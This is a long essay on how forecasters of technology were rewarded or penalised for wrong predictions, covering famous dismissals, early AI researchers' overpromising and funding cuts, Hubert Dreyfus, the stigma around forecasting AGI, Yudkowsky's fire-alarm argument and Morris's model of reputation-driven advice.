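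The physicist Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's speech the next day and thought of a way to release the energy, a nuclear chain reaction. It first worked on December 2, 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. In his recollections, *England 1933-1938* (1967), Szilard described thinking about Rutherford's remark as he walked through London. Rutherford died in 1937, before the chain reaction worked, so he never had to answer for his remark.

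Richard Woolley lived to see his dismissal of space travel proved wrong. In January 1956 he arrived in London from Australia to become Astronomer Royal, the head of Britain's national observatory, and told reporters that talk of space travel was "utter bilge". Pharos (1956), a Spectator columnist, thought he deserved "a special medal" for the remark, the sort of immediate reward we would expect from Amabile's experiments. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, 21 months later. When asked whether he stood by his remark, Woolley supposedly replied, "It depends what you mean by utter bilge" (Adam Smith Institute, *Reasons for optimism*).

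In the fuller wording that Nigel Watson gives in *Reaching for the Stars*, Woolley doubted that anyone would ever put up the money for space travel, and thought the same money spent on telescopes would teach us more. The astronomer Mike Dworetsky wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that Woolley knew all about the plans for small satellites. Dworetsky argued that Woolley's only mistake was failing to foresee that a major power would spend so much for prestige.

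Woolley kept his post until 1971, served as president of the Royal Astronomical Society, and then became the first director of South Africa's new national observatory. McCrea, in *Richard van der Riet Woolley 1906-1986*, blamed the "bilge" comment on a delayed 36-hour flight and wrote that it "should be forgotten". He also called Woolley's early doubts about radio astronomy reasonable and said the radio astronomers had been "just unreasonably lucky". McCrea knew Woolley well and was writing his memorial, so he had reason to be kind. But he did report a more serious complaint, that Woolley's continued obstinacy about space had held back British space science.

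### Who bore the cost

If that complaint is fair, Woolley's mistake harmed other scientists. Something similar happened to Robert Goddard, an American physicist who proposed sending a rocket beyond the atmosphere. On January 13, 1920, an unsigned editorial in The New York Times claimed that a rocket could not work in a vacuum because it would have nothing to push against. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the editorial as saying that Goddard "seems to lack the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools".

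The editorial was wrong when it was published, because a rocket moves by throwing its exhaust backwards and needs no air to push on. The newspaper corrected it on July 17, 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon. According to Motherboard, the newspaper wrote that further work had "confirmed the findings of Isaac Newton". Goddard had been dead for 24 years. According to Astronautics Now, the mockery had made him secretive, which harmed American rocketry. The editorial writer was anonymous, so readers could not single out anyone to ridicule for the mistake.

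Steve Ballmer, the chief executive of Microsoft, is the only one of the eight who may have lost his job over the technology he dismissed. In April 2007 he said, "There's no chance that the iPhone is going to get any significant market share." He guessed in the same answer, which is included in a list of "dumb" predictions compiled by Fortune (2008), that Apple might get 2% or 3% of all phones sold. Apple's share was 2.3% in early 2010 and 3.9% a year later, according to ITPro's *Apple and Android gain share as Nokia falls*. But he missed how much smartphones would matter. Apple sold more of them than anyone else in 2011, with 19% of that market, according to ITPro's *Apple on top in smartphone wars*.

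Ballmer left Microsoft in 2014. BGR's *Steve Ballmer Finally Explains* (2016) attributes his departure to the company's failure in phones. According to MacRumors (2016), Ballmer himself described a disagreement with the board and Bill Gates about making hardware, which came to a head over the phone business. If the iPhone did lead to his departure, it was because Microsoft had fallen behind, and he would probably have been in the same trouble if he had kept his opinion to himself. Someone without a phone business, such as a columnist, could make the same prediction without risking their job in this way.

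### Eating one's words

In December 1995, Bob Metcalfe, an inventor of the networking technology Ethernet, predicted in his column for the trade paper InfoWorld that the internet would "soon go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", as recorded by Elon University. He promised to eat the column if he was wrong, and did so in April 1997 in front of about 1,000 people at a conference.

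Metcalfe (1997), in *Eating My Collapse Column*, admitted that eating his column was partly a publicity stunt, "and look at all the publicity it got". He conceded that users had not lost a billion hours to any single outage in 1996. They lost 118 million in the worst one, at the internet provider AOL. But he still thought internet companies needed to cooperate more, and he wrote both "I was wrong" and "I stand by my story". His editor praised his "usual flair", according to The 1995 Blog (2015).

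Despite the stunt, network engineers were still sharing the quotation on a mailing list in August 2022, as an exchange between Fred Baker and Beckman (2022) shows. Baker recalled that Metcalfe had later renewed the prediction and had declined an invitation to speak about it in 1998. Metcalfe nevertheless received the 2022 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for his work on Ethernet.

The astronomer Clifford Stoll took much longer to recant. In his Newsweek column "The Internet? Bah!", published on February 27, 1995, he responded to the prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers online with "Uh, sure" (Poynter, 2015). Amazon began selling books that year, and Alaska Airlines was selling tickets online by the end of it. In 2010 Stoll admitted in a Boing Boing discussion that few of his many mistakes had been "as public as my 1995 howler". The 1995 Blog (2017) notes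 that the admission was not prominent, so many people who mock the column have probably never seen it. Stoll now sells Klein bottles, glass models of a one-sided surface, to customers who have little reason to care what he thought of online shopping.

In June 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically. By 2005 or so, he wrote, it would be clear that its effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". He won the Nobel prize in economics in 2008. His peers seem to have been lenient even before that. In May 2000 Robin Hanson, in *RE: Krugman critiques Dow 36K*, admitted wincing at the prediction but still thought Krugman worth reading on most topics.

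Strangers were less lenient, and when Krugman expressed doubts about Bitcoin in 2013, they circulated the old quotation to discredit him, according to Business Insider's *Paul Krugman Responds To All The People*. A failed dismissal hurts a skeptic because opponents can cite it to reject the next one, whatever its merits.

In 2013 Krugman defended the line by saying that he had written it for a playful magazine piece set in 2098 and had never meant it as careful forecasting. Snopes found that it came from "Why Most Economists' Predictions Are Wrong", an article in a technology magazine. Krugman said he must have confused the two, and admitted that he had been trying to be provocative and "got it wrong". The confusion may have been an ordinary slip, but it made him look better, because it made a forecast with a specific date seem like a joke.

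According to Econlib (2014), he had also told an interviewer "I was wrong, OK?" about his 1990s doubts that computers would bring a productivity boom. People were still using the fax machine line against him in 2018.

People kept quoting the original statements after these admissions. The admissions may have softened the mockery, but we can't tell without comparing these people with similar people who refused to admit anything. Ballmer came closest to refusing. In 2016 he said he wished he had thought of having phone companies subsidize the price, and some MacRumors readers complained that he still wouldn't admit the iPhone was simply a better phone.

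### Quotations to distrust

Some famous dismissals are false or distorted. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Sir Harold Spencer Jones* quotes him as saying "Space travel is bunk" as Astronomer Royal in 1957, two weeks before Sputnik. But Woolley had replaced him by then, and Dworetsky thinks the line is a garbled version of a remark Woolley made on a different date.

No record from the time shows that Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. The remark is still a famous example of failing to foresee demand for a new technology. Its most likely source is a 1953 meeting where his son told shareholders that IBM had expected five orders for a new machine on a sales trip and had received 18.

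Ken Olsen, the founder of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, seems to have said in 1977 that nobody had any reason to have a computer at home. He later said he had meant a central computer that controlled household functions such as the lights. That is a much less foolish opinion, but the evidence that he meant it is mainly his own account.

### Failures of nerve and of imagination

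In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke distinguished two ways of wrongly calling something impossible. In a failure of nerve, the doubter has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, he reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for a decisive one that is still undiscovered. Clarke thought Newcomb's mistake was a failure of nerve and Rutherford's a failure of imagination.

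A fair audience would penalize Newcomb more heavily than Rutherford, but people who collect bad predictions tend to list the two together. Newcomb's rule about size and weight is correct, and he acknowledged that it applied only if the bigger machine copied the smaller one's design. He also asked how a pilot could slow down without falling. But Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s before he died in a crash, so landing was clearly possible. Rutherford could not have known about nuclear fission, which scientists discovered after his death.

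Woolley's mistake about money doesn't fit either description well. He knew that rockets could reach space but misjudged what governments would pay for. Someone could have made the same kind of mistake about AI by being right about the technology but expecting progress to stall because nobody would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips.

Hindsight bias also makes Clarke's distinction hard to apply, because an honest failure of imagination can later look like a failure of nerve.

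### What the lists leave out

Arthur C. Clarke's first law is that when an elderly, distinguished scientist calls something impossible, "he is very probably wrong" (quoted in PJ Media's *When Newsweek Violated Arthur C. Clarke's First Law*, 2015). Lists of bad predictions would seem to confirm this even if it were false, because they leave out dismissals that turned out to be correct.

In 1901, Simon Newcomb described a case in which the skeptics were right. Congress had paid for a party to go to Texas and try to make it rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd, and hardly anyone remembers those scientists now. Newcomb himself dismissed a proposal for a balloon that would float because it had no air inside, since no known material could withstand the outside pressure. Nobody has flown one yet, but as a forecaster he is remembered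 for doubting the airplane.

Suppose inventors propose 100 technologies and ten succeed. Experts dismiss 80 of the 90 failures and five of the ten successes, so they are right in 80 of their 85 dismissals, or 94%. Someone who later collects only the five wrong dismissals may conclude that experts can't recognize a good idea.

Correct optimists also get little credit. In September 1997, nine months before Krugman's article, the economist David Henderson argued in the same magazine that computers were already raising productivity, whatever the official statistics showed. Seventeen years later, he reminded people of it himself on Econlib.

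The bigger problem for judging penalties is that the lists overrepresent famous people. An ordinary engineer who advised his employer to ignore the internet in 1995 wouldn't be on them, whether he lost his job over it or everyone had forgotten by the following year. Newcomb, Rutherford and Woolley were eminent before they were wrong, and Metcalfe had already helped to invent Ethernet, so we can learn little from their careers, or from Hinton's, about what happens to less distinguished people after a failed call. The lists also leave out the people who promised Congress rain, and without knowing what happened to them, we can't say whether the doubters were penalized less.

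## Did early AI researchers pay for predicting too much?

Among the optimists, the founders of AI have the careers we can trace best. On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers that the world already had machines "that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Computers would also write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon gave the talk, but it was joint work with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

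The chess forecast is the easiest to judge. Newell, Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw announced a chess program in 1958, and a ten-year-old novice beat it in October 1960, according to *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). In 1968 the strongest programs were still well below master level, as AGIRecord notes, and no computer beat the world champion until IBM's Deep Blue in 1997.

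Simon made bolder forecasts before his first ones came due. According to Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to replace people in every function in organizations in "much less than 25 years", and that more of the working population would be elephant drivers and wheelbarrow pushers. In 1965 he predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky forecast that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation.

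Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify simple images. The machine he built had a 400-pixel camera and eight outputs. In July 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected the perceptron to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. According to *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy*, Rosenblatt himself said perceptrons might be "fired to the planets as mechanical space explorers".

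### What became of the forecasters

Overly optimistic predictions did no visible harm to the careers of Simon, Newell and Minsky. Minsky won the Turing Award in 1969. Newell and Simon shared it in 1975, eight years after the deadline for their chess prediction, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. Newell held a named chair at Carnegie Mellon and published more than 250 works, according to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*. At AI's main international conference in 1977, six of the nine invited papers came from Simon, Minsky, John McCarthy and people taught by Simon or one of his students.

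Some people did remember the chess forecast. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who laughed at it because he "knew too much about chess", and for whom Simon was still the man who had made it. (He also misremembered it as part of a presidential address in 1956.)

The judges were honoring other work, so the prizes don't prove that anyone forgave the forecasts. Newell and Simon won the Turing Award for their contributions to AI, the psychology of human cognition and a programming technique called list processing, according to the citation printed with Newell and Simon (1976). Simon's Nobel was for research on how organizations make decisions, which the same chess expert called "nearly forgotten work" in his recollection on Chess Programming Wiki. As a rough comparison, McCarthy was much vaguer about dates, and he won the Turing Award too, in 1971. So bold forecasts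 don't seem to have kept the others from the field's highest honor, though the forecasts may have done smaller harm that we can't see.

Rosenblatt did much worse. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* that Rosenblatt was at first as prominent as the four men now remembered as the founders of AI. In 1969 Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published a book showing that a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections could recognize only a very limited range of patterns. Rosenblatt died in 1971, aged 43. According to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the 1980s the major AI textbooks left out neural networks or, like Elaine Rich's in 1983, dismissed them in two sentences.

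Simon had promised at least as much as Rosenblatt, so hype alone does not explain why Rosenblatt fared worse. It may have mattered more that Rosenblatt's rivals ran the leading laboratories and that people they had trained wrote the textbooks. These rivals favored symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Mikel Olazaran argues in Social Studies of Science that the official story, in which researchers had to abandon neural networks, was itself a result of symbolic AI's rise to power. Rosenblatt also died young, so he could not answer his critics or share in the later revival of neural networks.

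Minsky and Papert guessed that adding more layers to a perceptron would prove sterile, though they called this an intuitive judgment and said it deserved research. Deep learning has since proved them wrong. Their guess came close to predicting that progress would stall, and it did neither man any obvious harm. Rosenblatt's reputation, however, recovered only long after his death. A study by Dobson and Mosteirin, published by punctum books in 2025, describes him as "a brilliant scientist".

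### Who lost the money

The first large loss of funding came in machine translation. Dreyfus reported that five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on it in ten years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who reviewed the work, said early progress had persuaded many researchers that a working system "was just around the corner". In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, published a damning report, and American funding dried up.

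ALPAC's case was mostly about value for money. The panel found no shortage of human translators, judged machine translation slower and less accurate than human work, and saw no immediate prospect of a useful system. Overpromising had helped bring in the $16 million, but a program that had promised little and achieved the same results might also have lost its funding.

The British case is less clear. The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, to review AI, and published his report in 1973. He supported research on industrial automation and computer studies of the brain, but opposed ambitious attempts to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. An online history, *The Lighthill Report 1973*, presents the missed forecasts of Simon and Minsky as the opening for his attack. But Minsky's forecast could hardly have been missed by then,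 since he had given the field a generation and only six years had passed.

Lighthill did complain that no part of the field had yet had the major impact researchers had promised. In a passage quoted in *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), he said that hopes for automatic theorem proving "have been disappointed" by the combinatorial explosion, the tendency of possible steps to multiply faster than a computer can search them.

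The council also had other motives. *Lighthill 1973 Report*, an overview attached to an archived copy of the report, says the council wanted an "unbiased view" when Edinburgh was pressing for an American computer. But Agar found that the council had steered Lighthill beforehand, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer "quite a strong" one. Haigh says the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, where the senior scientists had been feuding for years. Agar also shows that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He would probably have disliked Michie's program even if nobody had oversold it.

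AI research at Edinburgh did suffer. *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007) describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics that lasted for a decade. The university broke up its School of Artificial Intelligence, kept one department and put Michie in a separate unit. When government money returned in 1983, the department's academic staff soon grew from 4 to 15. Lighthill maintained in a 1982 letter that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", but that is hard to reconcile with the department having only four academic staff before the funding returned.

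In 1973, the US Congress passed a law that stopped ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from funding work without a direct military purpose. Members were worried about the military's influence over universities during the Vietnam War. ARPA had been the main sponsor of the leading AI laboratories, so the law would have threatened their budgets even if a computer had become chess champion by the predicted date.

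### Did younger researchers pay instead?

It is partly true, as these cases suggest, that the founders kept their honors while others suffered the consequences. But Michie, who suffered most visibly in the 1970s, was not young and had founded AI research at Edinburgh in 1963. According to Lighthill, he "moved to the sidelines" and accepted early retirement in 1982. Unlike Simon, he is not remembered for a prediction that missed its deadline. He recovered to some extent, co-founding the Turing Institute in Glasgow in 1983 (Williams 2024).

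Some researchers kept their careers after losing a grant. When ARPA's money for the robot Shakey ran out, Peter Hart, who had worked on it, became known for his work on expert systems, ran an AI laboratory for the oil services company Schlumberger and then co-founded a company. Membership of the American society for AI researchers was growing quickly at the time, so there were evidently opportunities elsewhere.

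The claim fits the late 1980s better. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, had promoted expert systems as the equals of human experts and warned that only massive public investment could stop Japan from overtaking the United States in computing. The market for expert systems then collapsed. Haigh found no evidence that established AI professors left in large numbers, but grants became harder to get, leaving fewer opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Feigenbaum shared the Turing Award in 1994, in the middle of the slump, but no Turing Award went to AI for the next 16 years.

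We don't know how many young researchers left, or whether they would have done better in a field that had promised less. Some of them had jobs only because of the promises. Still, harm to someone else does little to discourage a forecaster. In the model of unequal penalties, *a* is the penalty a forecaster bears when their prediction of rapid progress fails. If sponsors respond to Simon's forecast by refusing a grant to a student ten years later, that loss counts toward Simon's *a* only if he cares about the student. Overpromising could therefore badly damage the field even though each prominent researcher had good reason to do it.

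### The skeptic at MIT

According to Brey (2001), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was a young assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he became involved with AI. He spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, studying the prospects for thinking machines. His report, published in December 1965, compared the field to alchemy.

Dreyfus thought that AI research kept repeating a pattern in which quick success on simple problems led to bold predictions and then to unexpected trouble. He argued that the programs did well where they could "count out" the possibilities, while people relied on abilities that he thought nobody could program, such as tolerating ambiguity or sensing which part of a chessboard matters without examining every move. He sorted intelligent activities into four types and concluded that significant progress in two of them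 would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

He was also rude. He said that claims about computer chess could serve as a model for studying "intellectual smog", and he accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of keeping quiet while their program lost.

AI researchers at MIT were harsh toward Dreyfus in return. Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, call it a legend that the researchers refused to eat lunch with him, but Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who rejected Dreyfus's arguments, recalled becoming "the only member of the AI community to be seen eating lunch with Dreyfus". According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, he did it deliberately, to show that this was no way to treat a human being. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled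 arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert also complained that people praised Dreyfus because they liked his conclusions, which any taxi driver already believed.

In 1967 Dreyfus played chess against MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later recalled "the great cheers of the AI crowd". *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur. His defeat was therefore weak evidence about the limits of computers, but it showed that programs had improved since his report, in which he had written that none could play even amateur chess. When he protested in print that he had never said a computer couldn't play chess, Simon advised him to cool down, "a recovery of your sense of humor being a good first step".

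Journalists later claimed that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, traced this to his account of the 1960 game, which only reported that a ten-year-old had won. Dreyfus accepted that computers could in principle solve any fully explicit problem, and chess is one. But he also listed chess among the "uncomputable games" and thought programmers would never capture an expert's judgment in rules for picking out promising moves. The day after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, he told a television audience that he had said "from the beginning" that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. That was defensible, but it left out his pessimism about achieving this in practice.

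Dreyfus's colleagues began punishing him before anyone could know whether he was right. He turned out to be right to doubt Simon's prediction, since no computer had become chess champion by the deadline at the end of 1967. His colleagues were reacting to an outsider who had insulted their work and, in their view, misunderstood it, not to a failed prediction that progress would stall. They might have kept eating lunch with a colleague who was equally skeptical but more courteous.

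Dreyfus lost the regard of AI researchers, but a philosopher's career doesn't much depend on them, and he gained a large readership elsewhere. The New Yorker led its "Talk of the Town" pages with his report in June 1966. He moved to Berkeley, published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and a sequel 20 years later, and did research on expertise for the US Air Force. Martin and Williams call him the most prominent philosophical critic of AI of his generation.

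Dreyfus's doubts seemed right for decades. As late as 2020, Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* judged that we were "still some distance" from the future that Simon and Newell had predicted. AI has since covered much of that distance. By October 2026, almost 60 years after Simon's deadline, it had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems, which settles any argument over whether a computer can discover and prove an important theorem. LLMs also cope with ambiguous everyday language, which Dreyfus thought digital computers could not do.

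Muehlhauser noticed that Dreyfus's case looks much better if Dreyfus meant only the kinds of program people wrote in the 1960s. On that reading his claim has held up well, because today's systems learn from data instead of following rules programmers wrote down. If he meant that AI's ambitions were "impossible in principle", as Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* summarizes his view, he looks badly wrong. Neural networks are programs running on digital machines, so they fall under the word "computers" that he used, even if his defenders could call them the different sort of computer he was waiting for.

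The advances have not stopped people from celebrating Dreyfus. Stager and Martinez, who admire Papert, describe teachers, journalists and artists sharing the story of a lone prophet whom MIT punished for telling the truth. They object that machines have since done the things he said they couldn't, although they overgeneralize about chess. Dreyfus died in 2017, but a living skeptic could benefit from a similar revival, since the people sharing his story seem to care more about how he was treated than about the details of his forecast.

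### Smaller claims and new names

Researchers also learned to promise less. Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained that nobody talked any more about reproducing the full range of human intelligence, and that he saw "a retreat into specialized subproblems". This caution was safer for the field's reputation, because someone who promises a better system for scheduling factory work can fail without discrediting everyone else who works on AI.

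Others renamed their work. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale imagined a backlash in which everybody "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Promoters were already often offering "expert systems" as a less controversial label than AI. After the market collapsed, companies sold much the same rule-based software under the name "business logic", and researchers kept developing neural networks under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

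Some researchers did not use the term "AI" for reasons other than its bad reputation. In Britain, according to Howe, the term "Knowledge Based Systems" described work that combined AI with methods from other disciplines. Many pattern recognition specialists had belonged to a separate research community since the 1950s, often in engineering schools, and had never needed the AI label. The IBM group that made great progress in speech recognition in the 1970s and 1980s did not regard its work as AI, though ARPA had classed its own speech program as AI.

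Researchers who adopted a new name for their work also gave up some of the credit. When IBM's statistical methods made speech recognition practical, this did little for AI's reputation, and people who had predicted that AI would stall could overlook it. That changed in the 2010s, when deep learning began to succeed and people started calling neural networks AI again.

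## Why was it disreputable to forecast human-level AI soon, and is it still?

After the slump that began in the late 1980s, AI researchers who talked about human-level machines risked looking naive or worse. Shane Legg did so anyway, and in 2002 he came up with the term AGI, which he and his former boss, Ben Goertzel, spread, though a physicist had used it five years earlier. In 2010 Legg founded the AI company DeepMind, now part of Google, with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

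Legg told TIME in 2023 that more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, he had estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He gave the same estimate in a 2011 interview. Most AI researchers dismissed it, and Legg recalled that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, had thought him "pretty crazy". He used to bring up AGI with DeepMind job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers".

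At Stanford in 2026, Hassabis similarly recalled telling British investors in 2010 that DeepMind would first solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. They were "quite confused" (McDowell, 2026). An article carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes him onstage in San Francisco in August 2010, stalling mid-sentence before he said "AGI". The writer thought he had just realized he was stating his ambition aloud, but also described him as nervous, so the pause may have been stage fright.

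People who later succeed have a reason to remember being mocked, since it makes them look braver and more farsighted. In an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, Hassabis said that in 2010 "almost nobody was working in AI". That must be an exaggeration, since Legg had started a doctorate at a Swiss institute for AI research in 2003, according to TIME. Investors also took DeepMind's founders seriously enough to give them a couple of million dollars.

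The doubters' own memories are better evidence, because doubters have less to gain from them. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and found most people there talking about the dangers of AI. He then wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about a nonexistent technology was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people. Some members had doubts too. The blogger henryaj, who joined in about 2013, recalls in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that a machine takeover "felt fanciful" at the time.

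The ridicule continued after large language models appeared. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that when he concluded from GPT-3 that a revolution was coming, people on his blog mocked him, saying the model was no better than a 1960s chatbot.

These people faced a penalty for making the forecast at all, before anyone could know whether it was right. Such a penalty means a forecaster needs more confidence before it is worthwhile to predict rapid progress, as does an immediate reward for sounding clever by predicting a stall. If the immediate penalty is as large as the penalty for a failed forecast, she gains nothing by predicting rapid progress even when she is certain of it.

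### The missing fire alarm

The best-known account of this fear is Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students complete a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people try to look calm while they check whether anyone else is worried, so everybody sees calm faces.

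Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that smoke under a door is a surer sign of fire than a ringing alarm, but people leave when the alarm rings because they know everyone else has heard it too and they won't look foolish. He thinks AGI will have no such alarm because every sign that it is close will be open to dispute, so people will never be able to call it imminent "without fear of looking stupid or frightened".

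Yudkowsky was mainly attacking the idea that work on AI safety could wait until AGI looked close, but his argument also gives reasons to distrust experts who say AGI is far away. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they achieved it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Most experts know less than the leading project does, so a breakthrough should surprise them even more. Yudkowsky also thinks that researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels. Work at the frontier always feels hard, even though better tools let a graduate student do in a week what the whole field could barely manage five years earlier.

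He once watched a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested putting away the dishes without breaking any, and scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, the best score on Winograd schemas had unexpectedly risen from between 50% and 60% to about 70%.

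Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists had no real model of future progress and had been saying what they expected the audience to applaud. They may also have been afraid to make a skeptical prediction that somebody could refute. Hassabis, who was in the room, could have told DeepMind to do whatever they named, as Yudkowsky notes. Saying that AGI was very far off carried no such risk. Under either explanation, the panelists found a vague skeptical prediction much easier to make in public than a precise one.

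### Did the argument hold up?

Some of Yudkowsky's evidence is weaker than it looks. He cites a survey of 352 machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years. Others were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky attributes the gap partly to respondents' sense of what they were supposed to say. But commenters on the essay pointed out that the second group had first given dates for four specific occupations, and then for one they expected machines to take over especially late. To be consistent, their date for all occupations had to be at least that late. The order of the questions might explain much of the gap without any stigma.

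The stories about Wright and Fermi don't prove much either. Another commenter compared forecasting to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the one comes up. Likewise, if an invention has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is always fifty years, but there is still a 4% chance that it will arrive within two. "Fifty years" can be a sensible forecast two years before the event, though it will look absurd afterward. Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "fifty years" when it was true, but he objects to how confident they were.

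His prediction that no event would settle the argument has held up so far. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI achieved them all, but people still didn't agree that AGI was imminent. The explainer gave a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. People still disagree about whether AGI is close.

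Yudkowsky was less successful in predicting that people would stay afraid to speak. By 2026 many prominent people were calling AGI or something more powerful imminent, though no agreed signal had made it safe to say so. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this. He credited Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell with making concern about AI more acceptable, and thought that talk of AGI within ten years might become respectable very shortly before AGI arrived. We can't fully test his claim about timing until we know when AGI arrives.

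### The honest adviser's problem

Yudkowsky's students hold back because they might look panicky. In *Political Correctness* (2001), the economist Stephen Morris explains why someone might hold back even if she doesn't care about her image and only wants to give useful advice. He imagines a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If she says so, the policy maker she advises may suspect her of racism and ignore her advice on other subjects. So she recommends affirmative action, but because she would do so whatever she thought, the policy maker learns nothing from her recommendation.

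To apply Morris's model to AI, suppose an official has to decide how much to invest in AI and thinks rapid progress and a stall are equally likely. An adviser has evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. The official thinks there is a 50% chance that she is honest and wants what he wants, and a 50% chance that she is a promoter who wants as much investment as possible whatever the truth is. He will ask her for two forecasts, and will learn whether the first was right before he asks for the second.

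Morris works backward from the second meeting, when the adviser no longer has a reputation to protect. An honest adviser then reports what her evidence shows, while a promoter always predicts rapid progress. An official who hears "stall" therefore knows she is honest and lowers his probability of rapid progress to 20%. If he hears "rapid progress", he raises it only to 60%, because she may be a promoter. Had he been 90% sure of her honesty, he would have raised it to about 75%. An honest adviser therefore wants a good reputation going into the second meeting, because the official will make better use of what she tells him.

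Now suppose that advisers spoke just as frankly at the first meeting. An adviser who predicted a stall would prove her honesty. One who predicted rapid progress would see the official's trust in her fall from 50% to 17% if she was wrong, and to 44% if she was right. Trust would fall even when she was right because promoters make that forecast more often than honest advisers do. Morris proves that this happens whenever the first round of advice carries any information.

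An honest adviser who cares enough about the second decision will predict a stall at the first meeting even when her evidence points to rapid progress. Once honest advisers do this, a prediction of a stall is no longer good evidence of one. Promoters also gain less by predicting rapid progress, since the official won't believe them and will trust them less afterward. In the extreme case, he learns nothing from anyone's forecast. Concern for reputation can also help by restraining or exposing promoters, and Morris shows that the benefits can outweigh the harm or the reverse.

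Forecasters who expected AGI soon had good reason to fear being taken for salespeople, since AI companies raise money on such forecasts. Even people who dread AGI can face this suspicion. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry's development. Cranks also predict AGI, whatever the evidence shows, so an honest forecaster has to worry about being taken for one of them as well.

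AGI forecasters are worse off in one way than the adviser in Morris's example, because the official in that example soon learns who was right. If he never found out, his trust in an adviser who predicted rapid progress would fall to 33% and stay there. Legg waited more than twenty years for the people who had thought him crazy to change their minds.

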